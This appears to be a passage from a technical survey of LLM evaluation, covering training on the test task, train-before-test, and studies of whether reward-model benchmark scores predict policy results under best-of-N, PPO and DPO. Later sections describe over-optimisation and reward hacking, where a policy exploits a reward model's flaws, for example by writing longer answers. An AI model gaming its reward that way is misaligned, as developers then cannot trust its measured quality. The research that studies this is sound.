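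A suite can also show what training made worse. Tülu 3's safety score, for example, fell while its mathematics score improved. According to Zhang and colleagues, instruction tuning tends to raise benchmark scores but make models worse at predicting ordinary text, so a developer who measured only bits per byte would conclude that it had damaged the model.

### Training on the test task

A further problem with comparing models from different developers is that one base model may have been trained much more on the type of question in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Unlike contamination, it doesn't require the test questions themselves to appear in the training data. A developer might add instructions to the pretraining data, rewrite documents as questions and answers,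 or choose the data mixture that scores best on benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a direct form of this, in which a classifier finds the documents most similar to benchmark examples and the developers keep the top 10% of tokens.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard the practice as legitimate or at least unavoidable. Their objection is to comparisons that ignore it. They tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and compared those from before November 2023 with newer ones, since reports on new models had begun to mention such practices around that time. To account for differences in computation, they fitted

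$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r.$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, and $C$ is the computation used in pretraining. The constant $c_e$ is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing, and $\alpha$ is the rate of improvement after that. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the average lead of newer models at equal computation. The team estimated $C$ as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, that is about 8.4 × 10²² operations.

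They then fine-tuned every model on the same material and fitted the formula again. The material was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 math problems with solutions for GSM8K.

As a check, they tried to create the same lead artificially. They took older models, fine-tuned copies of the larger ones on the same material, and compared the copies with the originals. Then they fine-tuned both groups further:

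| Lead, in points | MMLU, before equal fine-tuning | MMLU, after | GSM8K, before equal fine-tuning | GSM8K, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned copies of older models over the originals | 8.6 | 0.6 | 22.3 | 0.6 |

After equal fine-tuning, the newer models' remaining leads over older ones were not statistically significant. Older models gained much more from the fine-tuning, and some rose from chance level by more than ten points. Pretraining computation predicted the scores even better after fine-tuning than before, so the result isn't just due to all models reaching the same ceiling.

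Results on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag suggest that memorised test questions don't explain the lead. With cloze scoring, newer models had no significant advantage on either. When the team listed the options and asked for a letter, as in MMLU, newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. Because the questions were the same in both formats, the newer models' advantage probably came from handling the multiple-choice format better. A team testing whether newer pretraining data had taught models more science could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the format.

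The argument is weaker for GSM8K. Training a model on 600,000 worked problems probably teaches it some mathematics as well as the format, so equal scores afterwards don't show that the older models already had the skill. For MMLU, Wang and Heckel point out that the fine-tuning questions are largely reading comprehension. These teach few of the facts that MMLU tests, so familiarity with the format is a more convincing explanation there.

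### Train-before-test

This remedy, now called "train-before-test", is to give every model the same training before comparing scores. Zhang and colleagues tried it on 24 benchmarks with 61 base and instruction-tuned models of up to 14 billion parameters. For each model and benchmark, they fine-tuned on up to 50,000 examples for five epochs, or passes over the data, at each of three learning rates. They kept the version that did best on separate validation questions, leaving 1,464 fine-tuned models to test.

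Kendall's τ measures how well two benchmarks agree on the order of the models. It is the share of model pairs that the benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.52 before fine-tuning and 0.76 after. If there were no ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on about 76% of model pairs before fine-tuning and about 88% after. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

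The team also measured bits per byte on text written in 2025, after the release of all the models. For base models, the bits-per-byte ranking before practice agreed well with the benchmark rankings after practice, with an average τ of 0.78. For instruction-tuned models, τ was only 0.51. Bits per byte on new text is therefore a low-compute way to choose a base model for later training, but a poor way to choose among instruction-tuned models.

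A statistical analysis of all the scores also suggests that much of the apparent specialisation of language models may reflect differences in practice. One underlying factor explained 70% of the variation between models before practice and 86% afterwards, and models' scores on that factor rose with pretraining computation. The choice of benchmarks could exaggerate this pattern, however, because the team excluded six for problems during fine-tuning, such as more than 20% of models failing to improve, and only two of the remaining benchmarks have models write their own answers.

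Zhang and colleagues recommend making train-before-test a default part of benchmarking, but many benchmarks have no training questions, and some companies don't make it easy to fine-tune their models. The method also takes more computation per benchmark, though its supporters reply that fewer benchmarks are needed when the rankings agree. The scores help a developer choose a model to train further, but someone who will use a model as it comes needs the ordinary score, which includes any advantage from practice.

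The choice of practice material is a more serious difficulty. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. If the practice material can change a score that much, train-before-test can bring back the problem it was meant to solve.

### Practice without a training set

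Wang and Heckel's alternative trains the model on the benchmark's own questions with almost none of its answers. Reinforcement learning on one question with a known answer first teaches the model the format. The model then writes 32 answers to each benchmark question, and the software rewards those that match the most common answer. Changing the labelled question moved the MATH500 score by less than one point.

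This method also takes less time than train-before-test with supervised fine-tuning. For a small model on GSM8K, ordinary testing took 19 minutes, this method took 6.6 times as long, and train-before-test took 32 times as long. To check whether practising on the test questions led to overfitting, the team had models practise on half of MATH500 and compared their scores on the two halves, which were nearly the same.

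The labelled question matters on unfamiliar tasks. Without that first step, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time on a clinical diagnosis benchmark, because giving the same answer every time guarantees that its answers agree. The method also doesn't suit code, since correct programs can differ, so agreement between programs is a poor sign of correctness.

Wang and Heckel used their method to ask whether fine-tuning improves mathematical reasoning. In published results, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the base model by 27 points on average, and after practice the gap almost disappeared. The change was even larger for a Llama model with three billion parameters and Oat-Zero-3B, a version of it trained with reinforcement learning:

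| MATH500 accuracy (%) | Published | After practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.6 | 40.5 |
| Oat-Zero-3B | 50.0 | 46.3 |
| Difference | 49.4 | 5.8 |

A score of 0.6% is clearly a poor measure of the base model's mathematical ability. But this evidence is not enough to support Wang and Heckel's conclusion that many reported gains are not gains in reasoning. Their practice stage is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, much like the training they wanted to evaluate. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that reinforcement learning does improve the model and a short run provides most of the benefit. The two columns also come from different set-ups, which may be why Oat-Zero-3B scored lower after practice than in its own paper.

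DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its lead after fine-tuning, even with the 3,072-token limit. It had been trained on solutions written by a much stronger model, so it may have gained abilities that its base model couldn't gain from brief fine-tuning.

### Reward models are fine-tuned models too

A before-and-after comparison is awkward for a scalar reward model, because the language model it starts from produces no scores. Malik and colleagues instead compared their own reward models with one another. These are the best average scores on RewardBench 2 for each combination of starting model and data, across different learning rates and numbers of epochs:

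| Starting model | Tülu 3 pairs | Skywork pairs | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tülu 3 8B after instruction tuning | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B after preference training | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |

Using both sets of pairs gave the best average for every starting model. Qwen gained the most, 8.8 points over Skywork alone, but more than half of that came from the Ties domain, where its score rose from 56.0 to 87.6.

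The choice of starting model made about as much difference as the data. With both sets of pairs, a reward model built on the Llama 3.1 8B base model averaged 64.9, almost eight points lower than one built on Meta's instruction-tuned version. For Qwen, the reward model built on the base model averaged 68.2 and the one built on the instruction-tuned version 73.3. Instruction tuning thus seems to give a model abilities that it keeps when it is trained as a reward model.

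The three Tülu 3 versions have nearly equal averages with both sets of pairs, but different strengths. A reward model built on the final version scored higher on Factuality than one built on the instruction-tuned version (76.4 versus 73.3), but lower on Focus (84.8 versus 88.9).

Developers have usually trained reward models for a single epoch to avoid overfitting, but Malik and colleagues found that a second epoch sometimes helps. When they trained the instruction-tuned Tülu 3 8B on the Tülu 3 pairs at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, its average score was 60.0 after one epoch, 63.5 after two and 61.9 after three. At the higher rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the score fell with each extra epoch, from 55.6 to 49.8.

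Some of these differences are too small to interpret. Malik and colleagues list two pairs of runs with identical settings, and the scores in each pair differ by about one point (60.0 and 59.1, 72.9 and 71.9). Training for a second epoch improved Tülu 3 by more than that but raised Qwen's average by only 0.3. In the table of best scores, starting models with more attempts also had more chances at a high score. Most of the early trials used the instruction-tuned Tülu 3 8B, so Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's lead over it is unlikely to be due to luck.

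Reward models can inherit values as well as skills from their base models. Christian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten open reward models using word lists from psychology. Reward models built on Llama tended to favour words about agency (achievement and control), while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about communion (warmth and ties to other people). The difference persisted when the team trained reward models from both families on the same preference data. RewardBench 2 would probably miss this bias, because its wrong answers fail on facts, instructions, safety or relevance, and a reward model can reject them all whether it favours agency or communion.

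## Correlation studies: do reward-model scores predict results in use?

A developer who chooses a reward model by its benchmark score assumes that the score predicts downstream performance, which is the quality of the answers when the reward model is used to train a policy or choose among its outputs. Researchers test this assumption by scoring several reward models on a benchmark, using each one in the same training or selection procedure, and correlating the benchmark scores with answer quality.

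Results in use are hard to measure too. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that training a policy is an expensive and noisy way to evaluate a reward model. The result may also depend on the training algorithm, the amount of computation and other settings.

### Choosing among 16 answers

Best-of-N sampling involves the fewest such choices because it involves no training. Malik and colleagues had the instruction-tuned Tülu 3 8B write 16 answers to each prompt from seven evaluations: GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval+ (code), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning), IFEval (exact instructions), PopQA (factual questions) and AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended chat). Each of 113 reward models scored the answers, and for each prompt they graded the reward model's top-scoring answer as if it were Tülu's only one.

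Across 113 reward models, average scores on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with average results in use. If the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.82 to 0.91. Many of them probably share a starting model or training data, so the real uncertainty is larger. A strong correlation is plausible because both tasks require the reward model to pick the best of several answers to one prompt.

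Scores in the Factuality domain predicted the results best. Math scores predicted results on GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval+ particularly well. Focus and Ties scores were less predictive, since none of the seven evaluations directly tests those skills. IFEval and PopQA results were the hardest to predict, but they also correlate less with results on the other evaluations.

A high average can therefore mislead a developer if it comes from domains that matter little in use. One reward model trained only on Skywork's preference pairs beat its Tülu 3 counterpart on RewardBench 2 but scored lower in best-of-N, 49.2 against 53.6. The Skywork data mainly helps with Focus and Safety, which make up a third of the benchmark but hardly count in these evaluations.

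Malik and colleagues also tried generating the answers with stronger models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. These models were right so often that choosing among their answers mattered less, and results on the different evaluations stopped correlating with one another. The team therefore kept the weaker model, so the 0.87 correlation may not carry over to the much stronger policies that developers train now.

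### Training a policy with PPO

For the second experiment, the team used 17 of its own reward models to train the same Tülu 3 model with PPO. The prompts came from the Tülu 3 preference data. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks, and the version that Ai2 had trained with DPO averaged 60.3. These are seven of the 17 reward models, all but one trained for one epoch at the same learning rate:

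| Starting model of the reward model | Preference pairs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tülu 3 | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu 3 | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B, instruction-tuned | Skywork and Tülu 3 | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B, instruction-tuned | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B, instruction-tuned | Tülu 3 | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
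| Tülu 3 8B, instruction-tuned | Tülu 3 (three epochs, higher learning rate) | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B, instruction-tuned | Tülu 3, labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

Excluding the deliberately bad controls, nine reward models started from a version of Tülu 3 and had seen the Tülu 3 prompts in training. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, yet their policies all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7, about as good as the DPO version. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.5 on the benchmark. Much lower benchmark scores did correspond to worse policies. The three controls scored 41.4, 22.1 and 6.1, and their policies averaged 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0.

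The way the team reported results may have flattened the plateau. For each reward model, they tried several training settings and reported the best checkpoint. If a policy improved at first and then learned to exploit the reward model, the reported result would reflect only the improvement.

The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did worst relative to their benchmark scores. With the same training pairs, learning rate and number of epochs, the Llama-based reward model beat the Tülu-based one by 4.6 points on RewardBench 2 and 2.6 points in best-of-N. But the policy trained with it using PPO scored 5.9 points lower than the policy trained with the Tülu-based model, and barely higher than the policy before PPO. Malik and colleagues attribute this to lineage and say the reward model should descend from the same model as the policy. Repeating the runs with a weaker penalty on drift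 did not close the gap.

Both starting models descend from the Llama 3.1 8B base model and use the same tokenizer, so their lineages differ only in the training that came after pretraining. The team didn't establish why this difference matters. One possible cause is reward models' preference for text from their own family, which could pull a Tülu policy towards answers that it doesn't write well. The experiment used a single policy, so the reverse experiment, with a Llama Instruct policy and both kinds of reward model, would also help.

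Mismatched prompts had a smaller effect. Two reward models were trained only on Skywork's pairs, and not on the prompts used in PPO. The policies trained with them averaged 57.0 and 58.5, one to three points below most of the plateau.

The three Llama-based reward models also scored higher than the rest on the first RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE's correctness set, so a developer would not have noticed the problem by checking these other benchmarks. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to a model from their own policy's lineage, rather than download the reward model itself.

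### How a wide range raises a correlation

Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results, calculated from the published table, is about 0.72. Without the three controls, the correlation for the remaining 14 models is about −0.72. For the same 14 models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-N results is about 0.65. The PPO correlation is positive only because of the controls, which also inflated the correlations between benchmarks.

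Even without extreme points, correlations shrink when the candidates are similar. Suppose that results rise in a straight line with benchmark scores, with the same amount of scatter everywhere, and that the correlation over all models is $r$. Among models whose scores are spread only $k$ times as widely, the correlation is

$$r' = \frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + k^2 r^2}}.$$

With $r = 0.87$ and $k = 1/4$, this gives a correlation of 0.40. If scores and results both follow a bell curve, the model with the higher benchmark score gives the better result in about 84% of pairs at a correlation of 0.87, and in about 63% at 0.40. The 63% figure applies to a developer choosing among a few leading reward models, even though the published correlation is 0.87.

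For PPO, the linear relationship does not hold on the plateau. The correlation among the nine matched reward models is about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Two of the nine used identical training settings, but their policies still differed by 0.8 points, and the whole plateau spans only 1.2 points. Much of the difference between these policies may be noise, which no benchmark could predict.

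### Human votes on nine policies

Frick and colleagues deliberately chose nine popular, high-scoring reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard and used each to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO. The original Llama model first wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, most of which came from Chatbot Arena users. Each reward model then scored these answers. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen answer in a training pair, and an answer at a random position in the reward model's ranking became the rejected one. The positions were the same for all nine reward models.

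For six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the nine policies with one another and with three unaltered Llama models, without knowing which was which. Each policy received an Arena score, calculated from the 12,190 votes with the Bradley-Terry formula. The best policy scored 1216 and the worst 1172, a 44-point gap that means voters prefer the better policy about 56% of the time. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the unaltered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which scored 1178, but the differences were within the margin of error.

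RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these results. *Think Twice*, a 2025 paper on a generative reward model, lists RewardBench scores for five of the nine. The table combines them with two measures from the hard prompts in PPE's human-preference set, as published by Frick, Li and colleagues, in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*:

| Reward model | RewardBench | Accuracy on hard prompts (%) | Rank correlation over 20 models | Arena score of its policy |
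| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 87.6 | 62.1 | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5 | 62.4 | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 56.6 | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 61.0 | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.0 | 59.3 | 0.86 | 1172 |

Of the five reward models in *Think Twice*, the one with the lowest RewardBench score had the best policy. But the negative relationship depends entirely on that one model, because the other four policies are within four Arena points of each other. It is safer to conclude that RewardBench no longer helped to choose among top models than that a lower score was better.

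Accuracy on individual human votes was the best predictor of the Arena scores. How well a reward model ranked the 20 language models in the human-preference set had almost no predictive value. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, for example, made many errors on single pairs but still ranked the 20 models almost as the voters did. Such errors can cancel out in a ranking, but they cancel out less in DPO, where every wrong preference becomes a training example. Frick and colleagues suggest using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and rank correlation to choose a judge for comparing finished models.

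Accuracy on the correctness set also predicted the votes, though less well, and mathematics was its most useful subject. The area under the ROC curve, roughly the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, did better there. When the team adjusted the Arena scores for answer length and formatting, the human-preference measures became slightly less predictive, while the correctness measures did not. Some of the advantage of human votes as a predictor may therefore come from a shared preference for style.

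Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the Arena scores. It rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its accuracy in its weakest categories, such as coding or easy prompts, instead of by its average accuracy. They suggest that a policy can exploit any weakness during training. This explanation fits PPO better than it fits their own experiment, in which the policy wrote all its answers before the reward model scored them. A simpler possibility is that the reward model's errors in a weak category put wrong preferences into the training set. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites the higher correlation from weakest-category scores as a reason to build leaderboards that measure weaknesses instead of averages.

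Nine policies are too few to distinguish between measures with similar correlations, since the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared 74 combinations of measure and subject. With nine policies, a measure that has no real correlation with results has a 5% chance of showing one above 0.58, so about four of 74 such measures would do so by chance. The finding that accuracy predicts results and rank correlation doesn't is fairly believable, because it has a clear explanation. Confirming the exact order of the measures would require a second set of reward models.

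### An earlier test with an artificial judge

Human votes are expensive and noisy, so Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used a reward model's judgments in place of human ones. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct and reversed a different share of the training labels for each. They then took each model in turn as the ground truth and treated the other nine as imperfect approximations of it, which gave 90 pairs.

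For each pair, the team optimised one policy with the copy and another with the true judge. If $J(\pi)$ is the average score that the true judge gives a policy's answers, the result for the copy is

$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{copy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{judge}}) - J(\pi_0)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. If training with the true judge raises the average from 1.0 to 3.0 and training with the copy raises it to 2.5, the copy achieves 1.5/2.0, or 75%, of the possible gain.

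Accuracy on RewardBench items correlated with this result at 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. Kendall's τ was 0.66 and 0.47, respectively. Assuming no ties, accuracy therefore ranked about 83% of pairs of reward models correctly for best-of-N and 73% for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. The study did not penalize policies for drifting from their starting model, which probably made the PPO results harder to predict.

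Wen and colleagues also found that the test items that best predicted best-of-N results paired a middling answer with a poor one, while those that best predicted PPO results paired an excellent answer with a middling one. PPO moves the policy towards answers that score highly, so the reward model has to tell good answers from better ones. A test set of obvious errors may measure that ability poorly, which could partly explain why the PPO results in RewardBench 2 level off.

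The match between test prompts and real prompts mattered too. In best-of-N, a reward model's results on mathematics correlated at 0.61 with its accuracy on mathematics, and at 0.34 or less with its accuracy on other subjects. With PPO, the correlation for mathematics fell to 0.15, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt changes the policy's answers to others. Rewriting more of the test prompts steadily weakened the PPO correlation. Taking the test answers from the policy itself brought no consistent benefit, but adding more answers per prompt did, even when the total number of answers or labels stayed the same.

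These ten reward models differ only in their label noise and start from the same model as the policy, so the experiment does not test the effect of lineage. A reward model trained on randomly wrong labels may also fail differently from one with a systematic bias, such as a preference for long answers.

### Larger reward models and longer answers

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), from a team at NVIDIA, shows that kind of bias. The team trained reward models from four sizes of Qwen2.5 Instruct. The reward models' scores on the first RewardBench rose with size, from 92.0 at 7 billion parameters to 95.2 at 72 billion. The team then used them to train the same 7B policy and tested it on ArenaHard, where a language model judges answers to difficult prompts.

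The largest reward model produced the best policy once the team adjusted for style. The policy trained with the 7B reward model then lost much of its apparent gain, because it had raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers. The 72B reward model kept answer lengths much more stable, and its policy scored about 3 points higher on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Scores on code differed by no more than one point.

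In this comparison, the reward model with the highest RewardBench score also produced the best policy, but Wang and colleagues report that this isn't always so in their experience. They found low scores to be a reliable warning, but suspect that differences above 90 matter less than how easily a policy can exploit the reward model. The three-point difference in RewardBench scores gives little idea of how much the answers differed in length.

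Training settings also changed the outcome when the reward model stayed the same. With the 7B reward model, one set-up reached 46.6 on ArenaHard before training became unstable. Averaging the loss over each answer and limiting extreme rewards raised the score to 50.8. Similar changes made almost no difference with the 72B reward model. Comparing reward models under one fixed set-up may therefore penalise those that need more careful training.

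The NVIDIA results also complicate the rule about lineage. For the final models, the team used a reward model built on Qwen2.5 72B Instruct to train policies built on the newer Qwen3 base models. The 8B model that can switch its reasoning on or off rose from 70.0 to 90.1 on ArenaHard. The difference in lineage didn't prevent improvement, although nobody tested whether a matching reward model would have done better. The two teams agree about prompts. Wang and colleagues trained the policy only on prompts from the reward model's training data, because unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse.

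### Why the studies disagree

How a reward model is used has the clearest effect on whether its benchmark score predicts results, since Malik and colleagues tested the same reward models in two ways and got opposite correlations. Best-of-N resembles a benchmark because the policy stays fixed, whereas PPO keeps changing it. DPO, as Frick and colleagues used it, falls between best-of-N and PPO because the reward model judges only the original policy's answers, but its mistakes still affect the new policy's parameters. Training also depends on properties that accuracy doesn't measure, such as how far apart a reward model's scores are.

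The results also depend on how each study measured success. Malik and colleagues averaged benchmarks that mostly have right answers, whereas Frick and colleagues counted votes, which can favour an attractive style. A reward model that favours long, well-formatted answers could therefore look poor in the first study and good in the second. Wen and colleagues used another reward model as the judge, so their policies could score well even if people disliked their answers.

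Much of the remaining disagreement between studies comes from the range of reward models they test. Studies that include bad reward models find that benchmarks predict results in use, while studies of only the leading ones find that they hardly do. A developer can therefore safely use a benchmark to discard the worst candidates. If the reward model is intended for best-of-N, the developer can choose among the remaining candidates by running best-of-N on the relevant prompts and policy. These studies found no such shortcut for PPO, where a short training run with each remaining candidate is the more reliable test.

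## Theory and matched experiments: why equally accurate reward models train different policies

Two reward models with the same ranking accuracy can train a policy very differently, because reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are and which answers the policy generates. Researchers have studied this with proofs about simplified policies and with experiments that change only the reward model.

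### A correct ranking with almost no signal

Suppose a policy gives one of three answers to a prompt, each with probability 1/3. Answer a is the best, b is second and c is the worst. A "flat" and a "steep" reward model score them as follows:

| Reward model | a | b | c | Pairs in the right order | Reward variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 3 of 3 | 0.0003 |
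| Steep | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2 of 3 | 0.20 |

Reward variance is the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers to a prompt:

$$\text{Var}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar r(x))^2\big],$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of those answers. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled answers, so it measures how clearly the reward model separates them.

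In the simplest model of a policy, each answer has one adjustable number, its logit, and raising the logit makes the answer more probable. Training on reward changes the logit of answer $y$ at the rate

$$\pi(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big).$$

For answer a, this is 1/3 × 0.02 = 0.007 with the flat reward model and 1/3 × 0.63 = 0.21 with the steep one. If the true values of the answers are 1, 0.5 and 0, the policy's average true value at first rises about 22 times as fast with the steep reward model. The steep model's mistake about b and c does little harm, because both score below the average of 0.37 and both lose probability.

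Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a general version of this result. The time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance over the training prompts}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

For the scores above, this minimum is about nine times as long with the flat reward model. The proof starts from the fact that low variance produces a small gradient, which sets the direction and size of each training update. A small gradient could still grow quickly during training, so the proof also shows that the higher derivatives are small. The parameters therefore barely move, and neither the reward model's average score nor the true quality can change much.

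Razin and colleagues proved that a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can train a policy arbitrarily slowly, while one that ranks nearly every pair wrongly can train it quickly if it scores a good answer clearly above the rest. In a second theorem, they constructed two reward models that each give a high score to a different good answer. Each model quickly trains a policy that already writes its high-scoring answer fairly often, but slowly trains a policy that almost never does. Which reward model is better therefore depends on the policy.

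Best-of-N is different because it uses only the order of the scores. With two samples per prompt, the flat reward model picks answers with an average true value of 0.72. The steep one averages 0.61 because it picks c whenever the samples are b and c. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfect ranking is always optimal for best-of-N. This is consistent with benchmark scores matching results much more closely in best-of-N than in PPO.

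### Assumptions and the scale of rewards

The bound on training time applies to any standard language model that generates text token by token. The theorems that compare reward models assume a simpler "tabular" policy, which has a separate logit for each whole answer and so can't generalise from one answer to a similar one. All the proofs also assume exact gradients and extremely small training steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers.

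Rescaling the rewards increases their variance but may not improve training. Multiplying the flat reward model's scores by 25, for example, gives 13.0, 12.5 and 12.0, with a variance of 0.17. Razin and colleagues tried such rescaling in preliminary experiments, and the pattern of results stayed the same. They point out that when variance is low, the sampled gradient may consist mostly of noise, which rescaling also amplifies. Their optimiser, Adam, adapts the size of each update to the size of recent gradients, so it already offsets part of any uniform change of scale.

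To compare reward models fairly, the team put their scores on a common scale. They sampled ten answers to each of 500 prompts, then subtracted the mean from each reward model's 5,000 scores and divided by the standard deviation, which makes the total variance 1. Only variance between answers to the same prompt counts as reward variance, so after normalisation, reward variance is roughly the share of the total that comes from those differences rather than from differences between prompts. A reward model that gave every answer about cooking a 2 and every answer about law a −2 would have a large total variance, but the policy would learn nothing from it because all answers to the same prompt would get the same score.

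### Six reward models for one policy

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model that they first fine-tuned on instructions. Another reward model, ArmoRM, served as the ground truth, so they could calculate every policy's "true" reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of on-policy preference pairs, whose answers the policy itself generated, and pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers from other models.

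The team made the sixth reward model artificially by multiplying the ground-truth scores by 0.001 on half the prompts. This preserves the ranking of responses to each prompt but makes the score differences on that half very small.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
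| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Artificial, perfect ranking | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

They then trained a policy with each reward model, using RLOO with two answers per prompt. The true reward rose much more slowly with the artificial reward model than with less accurate ones. During the first couple of epochs, training with one of the imperfect reward models even produced a higher true reward than training with the ground truth.

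After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on UltraFeedback answers correlated at −0.51. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. Because only six reward models were tested, the 95% interval around 0.83 is wide, from about 0.1 to 0.98. The negative correlation for accuracy is also largely due to the artificial reward model, which was designed to combine perfect accuracy with the lowest variance. In a repeat with a one-billion-parameter policy, the correlation fell to 0.41 for variance alone but only to 0.89 for the average.

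One of the team's checks fits the theory less well. They rescaled the reward models to have the same average reward variance at the start of training, which makes the theoretical minimum the same for all of them. The variances from before the rescaling still predicted the gains, so something besides average variance must have contributed, perhaps how evenly a reward model spreads its signal over the prompts.

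Among the five trained reward models in the table, the one with the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback answers is the worst at ranking the policy's own answers. A benchmark such as RewardBench 2 also uses answers from many other models, so it could give a high score to a reward model that ranks the policy's own answers poorly. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this combination of accuracies tended to train policies poorly.

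In another experiment, the team trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, which scored from 65.4 to 90.9 on the first RewardBench. The best reward model differed from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest benchmark score but the highest reward variance with every policy. High variance makes a policy learn quickly, so the reward assigned by RM-Gemma-2B rose the most during training, but the model was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much.

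### Over-optimisation

A policy that learns quickly from an imperfect reward model will also sooner reach outputs that the model scores wrongly. The reward model's score may then keep rising while the true quality of the outputs levels off or falls. This is called over-optimisation, or "reward hacking" when the policy exploits a particular flaw.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a reward model as a substitute for human judgement, as several later teams did. The substitute can score every saved version of a policy at little cost, which shows when further optimization starts to make the policy worse. But if it shares a flaw with the reward model under test, such as scoring long answers too highly, a policy that exploits the flaw will appear to improve.

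Because of over-optimisation, the best reward model depends partly on how long training lasts. In the Pythia experiments, true reward was higher early in training with the imperfect reward models, but it levelled off sooner and sometimes declined. Policies trained with more accurate reward models usually reached a given true reward with less drift from the starting policy. Variance therefore matters most in a short run, and accuracy matters more the further a developer intends to optimise the policy.

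### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Ranking accuracy gives every wrongly ordered item the same penalty. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, instead classify a reward model's errors by their effect on training:

| Error | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| A bad answer scores above the best one | Harmful: the policy can end up writing the bad answer |
| A bad answer that the policy often writes gets a middling score | Harmful: the policy can get stuck on it |
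| A wrong score is still below the policy's average | Usually benign |
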